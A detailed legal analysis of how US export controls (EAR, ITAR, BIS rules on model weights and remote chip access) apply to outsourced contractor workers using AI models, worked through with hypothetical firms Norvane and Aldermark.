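BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must look into, for companies that sell computing services to help certain foreign customers train such a model. The danger was that the customer would end up with the weights, whereas someone using a finished model through a chat window does not get them.

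The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also removed a related rule that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

The EAR therefore no longer have an entry for frontier weights. BIS can still restrict them through rules on particular uses, countries or recipients, or by sending a provider another letter. A provider that wants to send weights to an overseas data centre still needs legal advice.

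### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over cloud services. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS restrict how foreign adversaries "access technologies, including AI chips, remotely through cloud computing services", as its sponsors describe it. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November, when WilmerHale reviewed its status. It will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it first.

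The bill matters to the argument over the June letter because BIS lobbied for it. If remote access were already an export, BIS would have had less need for a new law. That doesn't prove BIS lacked the power, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have. But the lobbying would help a company that challenged a future letter.

Even if the bill passes, ordinary user accounts would not automatically need a licence. BIS would still have to decide which kinds of remote access to restrict, and it would most likely target remote access to chips.

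### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November without waiting for Congress to act. As an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. The rule refers to "Super Intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence".

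In an unusual announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

The rule mainly targets a common way around the chip controls. A company in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers such chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power.

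The rule measures that amount in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A group's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs, and the threshold is 12 million. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s would exceed it, as would 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

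The rule counts data centers together if they share work as a single system ("linked data centers"), even if their only connection is digital. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

A company counts towards the threshold if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The worker's citizenship does not matter. A Singaporean who works for the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts, while a Chinese citizen at Norvane's Toronto office does not. BIS had confirmed in May that an older restriction on buying chips also applies to such subsidiaries wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

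Chip sellers must also obtain information about the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its users, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

These questions are broader than the headquarters test. A Chinese investor with a small stake in Norvane would not make Norvane a Chinese company, but a data centre operator might still have to find out about the stake. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that people or entities in those countries own or control. Holland & Knight also reads the rule as covering control as well as ownership. The rule may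 therefore apply to a firm with a powerful Chinese minority shareholder.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts supplying more than the threshold to covered companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country where the chips are, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. BIS can therefore regulate a service without calling it an export. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

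The only exception is for systems that do nothing but rank or recommend content or products, such as those used by online shops. Chatbots and coding agents don't qualify because they generate new content.

BIS also reinterpreted a chip control from 2023. It now maintains that exporters have needed a licence since then if a company with its headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It has invited violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Few contractor firms use close to half of a data centre's computing power.

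### Contractor firms under the November rule

In most cases, the rule does not cover a contractor firm's ordinary use of a US provider's model. Whether it applies depends on the firm's parent company and on where the chips are.

| Ultimate parent of the contractor firm | Chips in the United States | Chips in another country |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Macau and D:5 countries (Norvane, for example) | Outside the rule | Outside the rule for the firm's own use. Work for a client with a D:5 parent may count. |
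| In Macau or a D:5 country | Outside the rule's text | May need a licence if covered companies together get more than 12 million TPP |

Chips in the United States are outside the rule because nobody has exported them. As National Law Review points out, section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't apply to computing power rented from an American data centre. This is true even if the customer's parent company is in Beijing, although other export rules, sanctions and the provider's own terms may still exclude that customer.

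The harder case is a firm with a Chinese parent that uses a US provider's model on servers in, say, Ireland. The provider rents or owns the chips, and the firm buys only the model's answers. But the control covers computing power supplied "to or for" a covered company, and BIS explains in the rule's preamble that this includes supplying a customer outside the D:5 countries that is in turn "providing SI models to a D:5 company", according to Holland & Knight. The model provider could count as such a customer.

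"Providing models" is more naturally read as including access to a model as a service, not just handing over weights. Providers of closed models almost always supply them as a service, and BIS says the rule's purpose is to prevent the use of chips for "training or running" advanced models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) likewise reads the control as covering indirect access through an intermediary. A provider that serves such a firm from abroad should assume that answering its queries may count as providing a model.

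It would then have to work out how much computing power the firm receives, which is difficult because one group of chips serves thousands of customers at once. If the whole group counts, a single Chinese-owned customer could put a large data centre over the threshold. If only the firm's share counts, 50,000 workers would exceed the threshold once they used the equivalent of 223 B300s, or one chip for every 224 people. A workforce that runs coding agents all day might use that much, and other covered customers' use counts towards the same total. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity.

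Where a licence is necessary, whoever supplies the chips or runs the data centre must get it, not the contractor firm. But the firm will probably have to answer questions about its owners, because the chip seller must ask the data centre, which must ask the provider, which must ask its customers.

Norvane has no parent in a D:5 country, but it could still face such questions about its clients. For example, it might set up a managed service that uses a US provider's model, on servers in Singapore, to answer questions for a Chinese bank's local subsidiary. Norvane would then be supplying a model to a covered company. This would not affect its work for Aldermark, which is American.

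A firm may not know which servers process its prompts, and a decision about privacy can change which ones do. European clients often ask providers to process their data inside the European Union. If a contractor firm with a Chinese parent agreed to this, its work would move from chips in the United States, which the rule does not cover, to chips abroad, which it may cover.

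## Controlled technical information in prompts and answers

The information in prompts and answers may need an export licence even if a worker's access to the model does not. A worker can give the model a client's controlled drawing, or the model can produce controlled information that nobody gave it. In both cases, the possible export is the information itself, as it would be in an email.

### Client files in prompts

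When a Norvane developer in Kraków pastes one of Aldermark's files into a chat window, the file has usually left the United States already. If it contains controlled technology, Aldermark may have needed a licence before letting anyone in Poland download it, whether or not they use a model. Under the ITAR, too, giving a foreign engineer in the United States access to a repository can be a deemed export, as can a debugging session or video call about controlled code, according to Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*.

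A coding agent adds to the risk because it opens files the worker would never have looked at. The agent that investigated the pressure reading for the engineer in Pune read forty of them. If the agent runs on the engineer's laptop, every file it fetches goes to India, even if nobody there reads it. If it runs on a machine in Ohio and uses a model on a US server, only the answer goes to India.

The location of the provider's servers matters too. If the provider processes a prompt from Kraków in Ireland, Norvane has sent the file from one foreign country to another, which is a reexport and may need a licence. Sending the same prompt from Kraków to the United States is not a reexport.

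Source code can be controlled technology. According to eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, ECCN 9E003 covers aircraft-engine technology, including some algorithms and source code for the computer that regulates an engine's thrust. An outsourcer that maintains such code routinely handles controlled technology.

### Controlled information in answers

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that existing law covers some model outputs. The ITAR define technical data, and the EAR define technology, by what the information is for, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it. On this view, each answer is a separate transaction with its own content, recipient and destination, so nobody has to decide whether access to the whole model is an export.

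The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four leading US developers, with help from an expert who had done ITAR classification work for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of defence article. The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to bypass safeguards. But they didn't build anything to check the answers, so the tests don't show that the information would have worked.

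The problem extends beyond weapons engineering to biology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) report in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their advanced models often outperformed human experts in biology.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) makes a related point about the June order, suggesting that an answer that helps someone build cyberattack tools arguably counts as "information necessary" to develop an item, and so as technology under the EAR. Rozenshtein adds that this would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.

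The Harvard Law Review objects that answers a model hasn't yet written give users only potential access to controlled information, which BIS does not treat as a release. This is a good objection to using the theory to ban a whole model, but it doesn't help a provider whose model has already given controlled information to a foreign user.

### "Necessary" and "required" information

The theory is narrower than the phrase "information necessary" suggests. The phrase helps decide whether the EAR apply at all, but it doesn't settle whether an answer needs a licence. Many entries on the Commerce Control List cover only technology "required" for a controlled item. BIS defines "required" technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance.

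In an example from BIS, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using techniques A, B and C can make a version that runs at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though the manufacturer uses all five.

ECCN 9E003.a.1 covers technology "required" to develop or produce certain turbine blades that last more than 400 hours at 1,000 °C under a stress of 200 megapascals. They include blades grown as a single crystal, without the internal boundaries at which hot metal tends to weaken. A textbook explanation of why single crystals are stronger is not "required" technology. A furnace cooling rate that raises a blade's life under those conditions from 380 to 420 hours probably is, even if the manufacturer also uses it for less durable blades.

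Most engineering help from a model therefore falls outside an entry like this one. But the test is hard to apply to an answer that may be wrong. If the model invents a cooling rate that would ruin the blade, that rate isn't responsible for any controlled performance and arguably isn't controlled technology, but nobody can be sure it would ruin the blade without casting one.

A file's classification depends partly on facts outside the file. The ITAR cover technology for an engine's hottest parts if someone designed it specifically for military use or developed it mainly with Defense Department money. Aldermark may therefore need to know who paid for a process decades ago before it can tell which department's rules apply, and a model can't work that out from the process sheet alone.

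### Public information in new combinations

Models learn largely from public material, and the EAR's exclusion for published software covers published technology too. Under BIS's *Part 734*, published technology includes information in public libraries and on open websites. If a model repeats a cooling rate from a journal that anyone can buy, the rate is still public.

Khawam and Schnabel argue that an answer can lose this protection when a model combines scattered facts or reasons beyond them. They also point out, correctly, that a private reply to one user doesn't publish anything, but this matters only if the information wasn't already public.

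The argument for controlling combinations of published facts is strongest when the answer contains something new. If a model takes measurements from three papers and calculates a cooling rate that appears in none of them, the rate is new, unpublished information. The case for control is much weaker if the model only puts the three papers' findings side by side, because the exclusion for published technology contains no rule that public facts become controlled when someone collects them.

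A provider could ask its model to cite a public source for each technical value, which would help a reviewer separate these cases. A citation wouldn't settle every question under the ITAR, where information is in the "public domain" only if it is available through particular channels, such as bookstores and public libraries. According to Just Security, material that counts as published under the EAR may therefore still fall outside the ITAR's public domain exclusion.

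### The same prompt from Kraków and Toronto

Suppose Aldermark's test-rig repository contains the furnace settings for a civil turbine blade that meets the 9E003.a.1 threshold. A Norvane engineer asks a coding agent why one batch failed early. The agent, which runs in Ohio, reads the settings and answers that the furnace cooled too fast, quoting the correct rate. The engineer thereby receives the controlled part of the file without opening it.

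If the engineer is a Polish citizen in Kraków, the answer is an export to Poland. BIS's *§ 742.14 Significant items* requires a licence to send this technology anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The Strategic Trade Authorization exception lets companies send many controlled items to close US partners, including Poland, without a licence, but ECCN 9E003 excludes this blade technology from the exception, so the answer needs a licence. Showing the engineer the rate in Ohio would still need one, because that would be a deemed export to Poland.

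A Canadian citizen in Toronto could receive the same answer without a licence. If the engineer is instead an Iranian citizen with a Canadian work permit but not permanent residence, the answer can still go to Canada. However, letting the engineer read it is a deemed reexport to Iran, which normally needs a licence.

Section 734.20 may offer a way around this. It allows a company outside the United States that may lawfully hold the technology to share it with some foreign employees without a licence. Norvane's Canadian subsidiary would have to employ the engineer on a regular basis, release the information only in Canada or the United States, and have effective procedures against diversion. It would also have to meet one of several other conditions, such as having the engineer sign a non-disclosure agreement and screening them for "substantive contacts" with countries in Group D:5, which includes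 Iran.

These contacts include regular travel, business relationships and a salary from such a country. Iranian citizenship alone does not rule the engineer out, but regular trips to Tehran would create a presumption of risk. Norvane would need to check US sanctions on Iran separately.

Even then, the exception covers only releases "by an entity outside the United States". It fits best if Norvane's Canadian subsidiary holds the account and passes the answer to its employee. If Aldermark holds the account and the answer goes straight from Ohio to the engineer, Norvane may not be able to use the exception.

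So without a licence, the Polish engineer can't receive the answer in Kraków, but the Iranian engineer might be able to receive it in Toronto.

Rewriting the answer would not remove the control. The EAR often does not apply to foreign technology that contains only a small share of controlled American technology, but BIS sets no minimum share for this kind of blade technology. If the Kraków office obtained a licence and put the cooling rate into its own 300-page manual, the EAR would apply to the manual too.

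### The exporter and what each company must know

Khawam and Schnabel argue that the provider is the exporter when it both develops and runs the model. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. A provider decides who can use its model and which requests the model refuses, even if its control is imperfect.

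This argument is persuasive when the model produces the controlled information from its own training, but less so for the turbine-blade prompt. There, Aldermark looks much more like the exporter than the provider does, because Aldermark put the settings in the repository, connected the agent and gave Norvane access, while the provider processed text whose history it couldn't see.

Norvane's foreign offices fall outside the EAR's definition of an exporter because they are not in the United States, but they must still follow the rules on reexports. A worker who sends an agent to fetch a forbidden file could also break the rules, because section 734.15 requires authorisation for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person". This applies even though Khawam and Schnabel may be right that a foreign user can't be the exporter because the user is the recipient.

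A company can face civil penalties without knowing that it broke the rules. According to Just Security, a provider could therefore be liable even if a user tricked the model into disclosing controlled technical information. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

Knowledge also matters for some rules, such as the one on giving out passwords. BIS counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and it can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoids the facts. An Aldermark administrator who gives Norvane a repository password after a colleague has warned about the old military folder would find it hard to claim ignorance. The same could be true of a manager who cancels a review of the repositories for fear of what reviewers might find.

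Norvane may know only that its engineer is Iranian, Aldermark may know only that the cooling rate is controlled, and the provider may know neither. They need to exchange this information before the work starts, because civil liability doesn't depend on which of them knew what.

### End-to-end encryption

Both the EAR and the ITAR exempt some encrypted data. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. The encryption must also meet a federal standard or be at least as effective.

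"End-to-end" means the data stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it. The encryption can start at the sender's security boundary and end at the recipient's, provided each boundary is in that party's own country. Aldermark could therefore keep an encrypted backup in Ireland without exporting it, as long as the storage company had no key.

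The ITAR counterpart, eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, is stricter and requires the intended recipient to be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone else with authorisation to receive the data. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2019), the State Department created the exemption for secured data that people send through or store on foreign communications infrastructure.

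Unlike a storage company, a model provider has to decrypt a prompt on its server before the model can answer it. If Aldermark uses a model to pass information to a Norvane engineer, the provider looks like a third party with the means of decryption, and the exemption fails.

Aldermark has a better argument if it sends a file to the provider only for analysis, because the provider could then be the intended recipient. Under the EAR, the exemption might then cover a file on its way to a server in Ireland. Relying on this would be risky, since the exemption covers sending, taking and storing data but doesn't mention processing it. Under the ITAR, the argument fails unless the recipient in Ireland has authorisation.

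Some chips can process data in a sealed area that the server's operator can't inspect. A provider using these chips might argue that it never receives the means of decryption. Neither rule mentions this technique, so a company would be wise to ask the regulators before relying on it.

Aldermark can avoid most of these questions for its own US staff by using a server in the United States run by a US company. Sending technology, encrypted or not, to someone in the United States who isn't a foreign person is not an export. Encryption can't solve the problem of the engineer in Kraków, because the cooling rate is released once the engineer reads it in the answer.

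### Practical measures and their limits

The most useful step is for Aldermark to classify its repositories before anyone connects an agent to them. It can then keep agents out of every folder it hasn't reviewed, including the forgotten one with the military specifications. Classifying technical information typically takes an expert hours, according to Just Security. File types are a poor guide, since a log or a comment in ordinary source code can contain the controlled number. Repositories also change every day, so Aldermark would have to check new files as they arrive.

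Controlled projects should have a separate workspace, with their own repositories, accounts, agent connections and saved conversations. Norvane could admit the Canadian citizens in Toronto to the turbine-blade workspace and keep the Kraków team out until a licence arrives. The model's answers have to stay in that workspace too, because even a two-line summary may contain the cooling rate. Separation still depends on the workers, since an engineer on both projects can remember a controlled figure and type it into the wrong workspace.

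Output filters can catch some mistakes, but they can't make a full export decision, which requires judging the technical content, the recipient's nationality and location, and whether the information was already public. Khawam and Schnabel doubt that current systems can make these judgments reliably, especially when the controlled material appears inside an ordinary coding task. Blocking every question about aerospace or advanced manufacturing would make the model useless to a company like Aldermark.

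A narrower filter is more practical. Aldermark could supply a list of project names, document markings and sensitive values, and the filter could block any answer containing an item on the list. It would miss values that the model had converted into different units and controlled information that the model had derived.

Some providers and cloud companies offer US-only or government versions of their services, which may limit where the servers are and which staff can reach the data. Such a version can suit Aldermark's American engineers. It doesn't let Norvane's workers abroad receive controlled answers, because an answer from a US server is still an export when it reaches Poland. It also doesn't remove the risk of a deemed export to a foreign engineer in Aldermark's own office.

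Universities, national laboratories and defence companies already manage these risks with technology control plans, which set out who may see which information and how the organisation will enforce the limits. Khawam and Schnabel recommend that AI companies' plans include personnel screening, physical and digital security, training, regular audits and logs of how staff use internal models. A written security plan with screening procedures could also help Norvane's Toronto office qualify for the exception that would let the Iranian engineer see the cooling rate.

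Providers need such plans for their own models too. An unreleased model may be more capable than the public version and lack its safeguards, so foreign employees or contract raters who test it could receive controlled answers. If a provider pays someone in Manila to test whether an unreleased model will reveal missile technology, and it does, that disclosure may be an illegal export. The provider should give that work to people who may lawfully see the answers, or get authorisation first.

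## Which workers may be given access: nationality, employment status and ownership

Several tests determine whether a contractor worker may use a model or see a particular answer from it. A worker can pass one and fail another, and some of the results change when the worker travels to another country.

| Test | What counts | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship or residence | Under the EAR, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Under the ITAR, every citizenship the person has ever held. | Controlled technical information; orders like those of June 2026 |
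| Location | The country where the worker receives the answer | Export rules; providers' lists of supported countries |
| Employment status | Whether the worker is a regular employee or a close equivalent | Some exceptions to the export rules; the letter of 26 June |
| Employer's headquarters and owners | Where the parent company is based and who holds the shares | Providers' bans; the November 2026 chip rule; BIS's suspended 50% rule |
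| Restricted-party lists | Whether the worker, the employer or a major owner is on a US list | Sanctions and export rules |

Most of Norvane's 50,000 workers use an ordinary model for work that involves no controlled information. For them, only location, ownership and the lists normally matter. Citizenship and employment status also matter when the work involves controlled information, such as Aldermark's turbine-blade settings, or when the government restricts the model itself.

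### Citizenship and permanent residence

US permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR, so an Indian citizen with a green card can read the blade settings in Ohio without a licence, but an Indian colleague on a temporary work visa needs one.

Someone who becomes a permanent resident of another country is still a foreign person, but the EAR go by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The Chinese citizen in Norvane's Toronto office has become a permanent resident of Canada, so the engineer counts as Canadian and can see the blade settings in Toronto without a licence.

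The ITAR are stricter. Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, showing technical data to a foreign person in the United States is an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship and to any country where they hold permanent residence. If the Toronto engineer visits Ohio and opens the forgotten military folder, Aldermark has exported its contents to Canada and China.

The EAR classify dual nationals by their most recent citizenship, while the ITAR count every citizenship they hold or have held. Under the EAR, a Russian engineer in Kraków who added Polish citizenship in 2020 counts as Polish, but a Polish-born colleague who added Russian citizenship last year counts as Russian. Under the ITAR, both count as Russian as well as Polish, and renouncing Russian citizenship would not change that.

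### Employees and contract workers

Employment status matters mainly because some exceptions cover only a company's own staff. One is section 734.20 of the EAR, for companies outside the United States that may lawfully hold the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* contains these routes:

- Paragraph (a) covers people whose own country could receive the technology without a licence or under a licence exception. They need not be employees, but the company has to know their nationality.
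- Paragraph (b) covers regular employees who are citizens only of countries in Group A:5, the closest US export partners, such as Poland. The release must take place in one of those countries or in the United States.
- Paragraph (c), the route that might let the Iranian engineer in Toronto see the blade settings, covers other regular employees if the company meets the conditions on screening and diversion.

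The dual nationals in Kraków can't use paragraph (b), because neither is exclusively a citizen of an A:5 country. A firm that relies on paragraph (b) also has to recheck the A:5 list from time to time, because its membership changes. The Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, in a letter about one such change, described a country moving to A:5 directly from groups that the United States uses for proliferation concerns.

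For paragraphs (b) and (c), a "permanent and regular employee" is someone the company employs permanently, meaning for "not less than a year". It isn't clear whether a new hire with an open-ended contract qualifies on the first day or only after twelve months.

A contract worker can also qualify, but must have a long-term relationship with the company and work for it full time and exclusively. The company must set the worker's schedule and duties, and the worker must sign a nondisclosure certification. The worker must work at the company's premises or at a location it assigns, which can be a remote site. A staffing agency that supplied the worker can have no other part in the work, and it needs its own authorisation to access controlled technology.

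About 17 of Norvane's 50 workers in Manila come from a staffing agency. They could meet this definition if Norvane manages them directly and they have no other jobs. They would not meet it if the agency had its own team leader in the office assigning tasks, which is common in outsourcing.

The ITAR's definition of a regular employee, in section 120.64 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is similar to the EAR's but narrower for contract workers. It requires them to work "at the company's facilities" and does not mention remote sites. An agency worker who logs in from a flat in Manila can therefore meet the EAR's definition but not the ITAR's. A permanent employee working directly for Norvane from a flat in the same city meets both, because the ITAR does not specify where direct employees must work.

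It is unclear from the passages Semafor quoted from Lutnick's letter of 26 June whether an approved organisation's "foreign national employees" include contractors. A company could argue that they do, because Lutnick acted under the EAR, where BIS already counts some contract workers as employees. The letter also dealt with deemed exports and reexports, the transactions to which that definition applies.

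The narrower reading is safer. BIS wrote its definition of "permanent and regular employee" for section 734.20, and Lutnick didn't use that phrase. He had also approved a list of organisations. If any of them could add outside workers by calling them employees, the list would have restricted access much less.

Even with the broad reading, most outsourced workers would not have qualified as employees of the client:

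| Worker | Norvane's regular employee? | Aldermark's, if the same definitions applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent Norvane engineer in Pune, whom Norvane manages | Yes | No, because Norvane directs the work |
| Full-time agency worker in Manila, whom Norvane manages | Yes under the EAR; under the ITAR, only at Norvane's premises | No |
| Permanent Norvane engineer lent to Aldermark full time, with Aldermark setting hours and tasks | Yes, as long as Norvane remains the employer | Possibly under the EAR; under the ITAR, only at Aldermark's premises |
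| Freelancer with several customers | No | No |

The lent engineer would also need a long-term placement and a nondisclosure certification, and Norvane would have to stay out of the work. Aldermark would have to manage the engineers itself, not just change their job titles, and clients usually sign outsourcing contracts to avoid managing the workers.

This matters less for the permanent exception in section 734.20. Norvane's foreign offices can use that exception, but Aldermark can't use it from Ohio, whatever its relationship with the engineers.

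### Owners, supported countries and restricted-party lists

A provider can refuse customers whom export law would allow. Anthropic already barred use of its services in China and some other unsupported regions, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in those regions, wherever the companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in unsupported regions.

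Anthropic argued that a Chinese parent company can be legally required to share data or help intelligence services, and that the staff of its foreign subsidiary may be unable to resist, whatever they personally want. Anthropic also feared that such companies would use distillation to improve competing models.

OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A contractor firm that uses several providers needs to check each one's supported countries and ownership rules, because an account that is lawful under the EAR may still breach a contract.

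Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply the list of supported regions to both a customer and its users. Norvane is responsible for everything that happens under its account, and Anthropic can ask it for information to verify its identity and how it uses the service. The terms also forbid Norvane from giving access to anyone whom US sanctions or export law excludes.

If a Chinese group bought 60% of Norvane's Indian parent, Anthropic's policy would exclude the whole company, including the Canadian citizens in Toronto, even though no worker's citizenship, location or job had changed. The EAR would not automatically treat the engineers in Pune as Chinese, since the deemed export rules depend on their own citizenship or residence. The November chip rule, which depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, could apply to Norvane's use of models on chips abroad.

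BIS's Affiliates Rule, or 50% rule, would matter only if the Chinese group were on certain US lists or were an affiliate that the rule covers. BIS adopted the rule in September 2025 to extend restrictions on companies on those lists to foreign companies in which they hold at least 50%. Before then, a separate subsidiary generally wasn't subject to its parent's restrictions unless it was also on the Entity List, BIS's main list of restricted foreign parties.

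BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 during a trade truce with China, and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will take effect again on that date unless BIS acts. When it returns depends at least as much on the trade talks as on any assessment of the companies it covers.

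According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners, so a firm in which one listed company holds 30% and another holds 20% reaches the threshold. It also counts covered stakes held through intermediate companies. Control alone doesn't count, so a listed company with 40% of the shares and most of the board seats would not bring the firm under the rule, although an exporter should investigate.

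The thresholds also differ slightly. A firm owned equally by a listed Chinese company and an Indian partner would fall under the BIS rule, once that rule returns, but would not meet Anthropic's "more than 50%" threshold. Anthropic could still exclude the firm, because its policy covers control through an ownership structure and treats majority ownership as one example.

The BIS rule restricts exports, reexports and transfers of items subject to the EAR, not every dealing with an affected firm. It could stop Aldermark from sending some source code to Norvane. It might also stop Norvane from using a model through a chat window, but that depends on whether access to a model is an export, which is unsettled.

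Lawyers disagree about how much checking BIS expects during the suspension. The rule added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign company but can't tell how much. Crowell & Moring advises that the duty to resolve this still applies, while National Law Review describes it as something companies should prepare for by January. A cautious provider would find out the size of the stake now.

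The Treasury Department's own 50% rule, which is in force regardless, blocks dealings with a company if people or companies under blocking sanctions together own at least half of it. Treasury can also sanction individuals by name, so a worker with an acceptable passport and employer could still be off limits. Screening 50,000 names will produce false matches, particularly for common surnames, and someone has to resolve them before any worker is cut off.

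### A traveller and a freelancer

The Kraków developer who secretly works from a relative's flat abroad is a Polish citizen, but if the flat is in China, using Claude there still breaches Anthropic's terms, even to fix Norvane's payroll software. Anthropic could then suspend some or all of Norvane's access, although the work may not have needed an export licence.

An answer containing the blade settings would be more serious because it would send controlled technology to China. The developer's Polish passport would make no difference. Section 734.20 would not help either, because it exempts releases that would otherwise be restricted by the recipient's nationality, not transfers of information to another country.

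The trips could matter back in Kraków if the developer were a Brazilian citizen whom Norvane had cleared under paragraph (c), because regular travel to a D:5 country counts as a substantive contact. So does "recent or continuing contact" with that country's nationals. Read literally, that phrase could cover weekly calls to a grandmother as well as meetings with a state-owned weapons maker, so the screener needs to use some judgment.

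A freelancer two subcontracts down is a difficult case for other reasons. Suppose Norvane hires a data-work company in Manila, which passes some tasks to a small agency. The agency pays a Kenyan citizen living in Manila per completed task. The freelancer chooses their own hours and works for other customers, so they do not count as Norvane's regular employee under either definition.

Norvane could still share technology under paragraph (a) if Kenya could receive it without a licence. But Norvane would need to know the freelancer's nationality, and it may not even know their name. If the freelancer is a Filipino citizen, there is no deemed reexport to another country. But giving the technology to a new user in the Philippines can still be an in-country transfer, which a licence that names only Norvane might not permit.

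None of this rules out an ordinary account for tasks without controlled information. Norvane would need to confirm that its contract with the provider allows subcontractors to use its seats, since Anthropic's terms prohibit unapproved resale. It would also have to check the two companies in between against sanctions lists. If Norvane can't identify the worker at the bottom of the chain, it shouldn't let that person handle Aldermark's controlled files.

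### The case for screening by nationality

The argument for screening workers by nationality starts from the fear behind the June order. The US worried that foreign military-intelligence services would obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A government can pressure its citizens through relatives, property and criminal law, even when they live abroad. Anthropic's reasoning about Chinese-owned companies therefore applies to some individuals too, because a worker who doesn't want to help a foreign intelligence service may have little choice.

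Citizenship also has practical advantages. It appears on an official document, a clerk can record it the same way for everyone, and the company doesn't have to judge anyone's loyalty. Companies that handle controlled technology often need to know it anyway, because the deemed export rules depend on it.

But nationality does not reliably predict whether a particular person will leak something. Under the screening procedure in section 734.20 of the EAR, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". As the two dual nationals in Kraków show, the order in which someone acquired their passports may reveal little about their ties.

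Excluding workers by citizenship can leave most of the risk of leaks in place. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 of Norvane's 50,000 workers are citizens of D:5 countries, and that each is ten times as likely to leak client data as each of the other 49,500. Excluding all 500 would prevent only about 9% of expected leaks, because the other workers are so much more numerous.

Supporters of screening by nationality can answer that one weapons design sent to a hostile army may do more damage than many passwords sold to criminals. That is a reasonable argument for strictly screening workers who could obtain such a design, but not for an order as broad as the one in June.

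A check on workers' nationality would also not have addressed officials' reported concern about a South Korean telecoms company's ties to China, because those ties would have been the same even if every employee with a login had been South Korean.

### US discrimination law

Companies in the United States can break the law by screening workers too much as well as too little. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally prohibits employers from discriminating in hiring based on citizenship, immigration status or national origin, and limits the documents they can demand.

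In May 2021 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne settled a Justice Department claim that it had reserved 12 mechanic jobs for US citizens. The department concluded that the company wrongly thought the ITAR required this, according to Covington's *Achieving compliance in hiring under US export control and anti-discrimination laws* (2024). Aerojet paid $37,008, or $3,084 per job, and had to train its staff in the law.

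General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 over its document checks on non-citizen workers. According to the Justice Department, the company required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, even though they are US persons and need no export authorisation. It had also combined its export check with its check on whether new employees could work in the United States, which led it to demand unnecessary documents from non-citizens.

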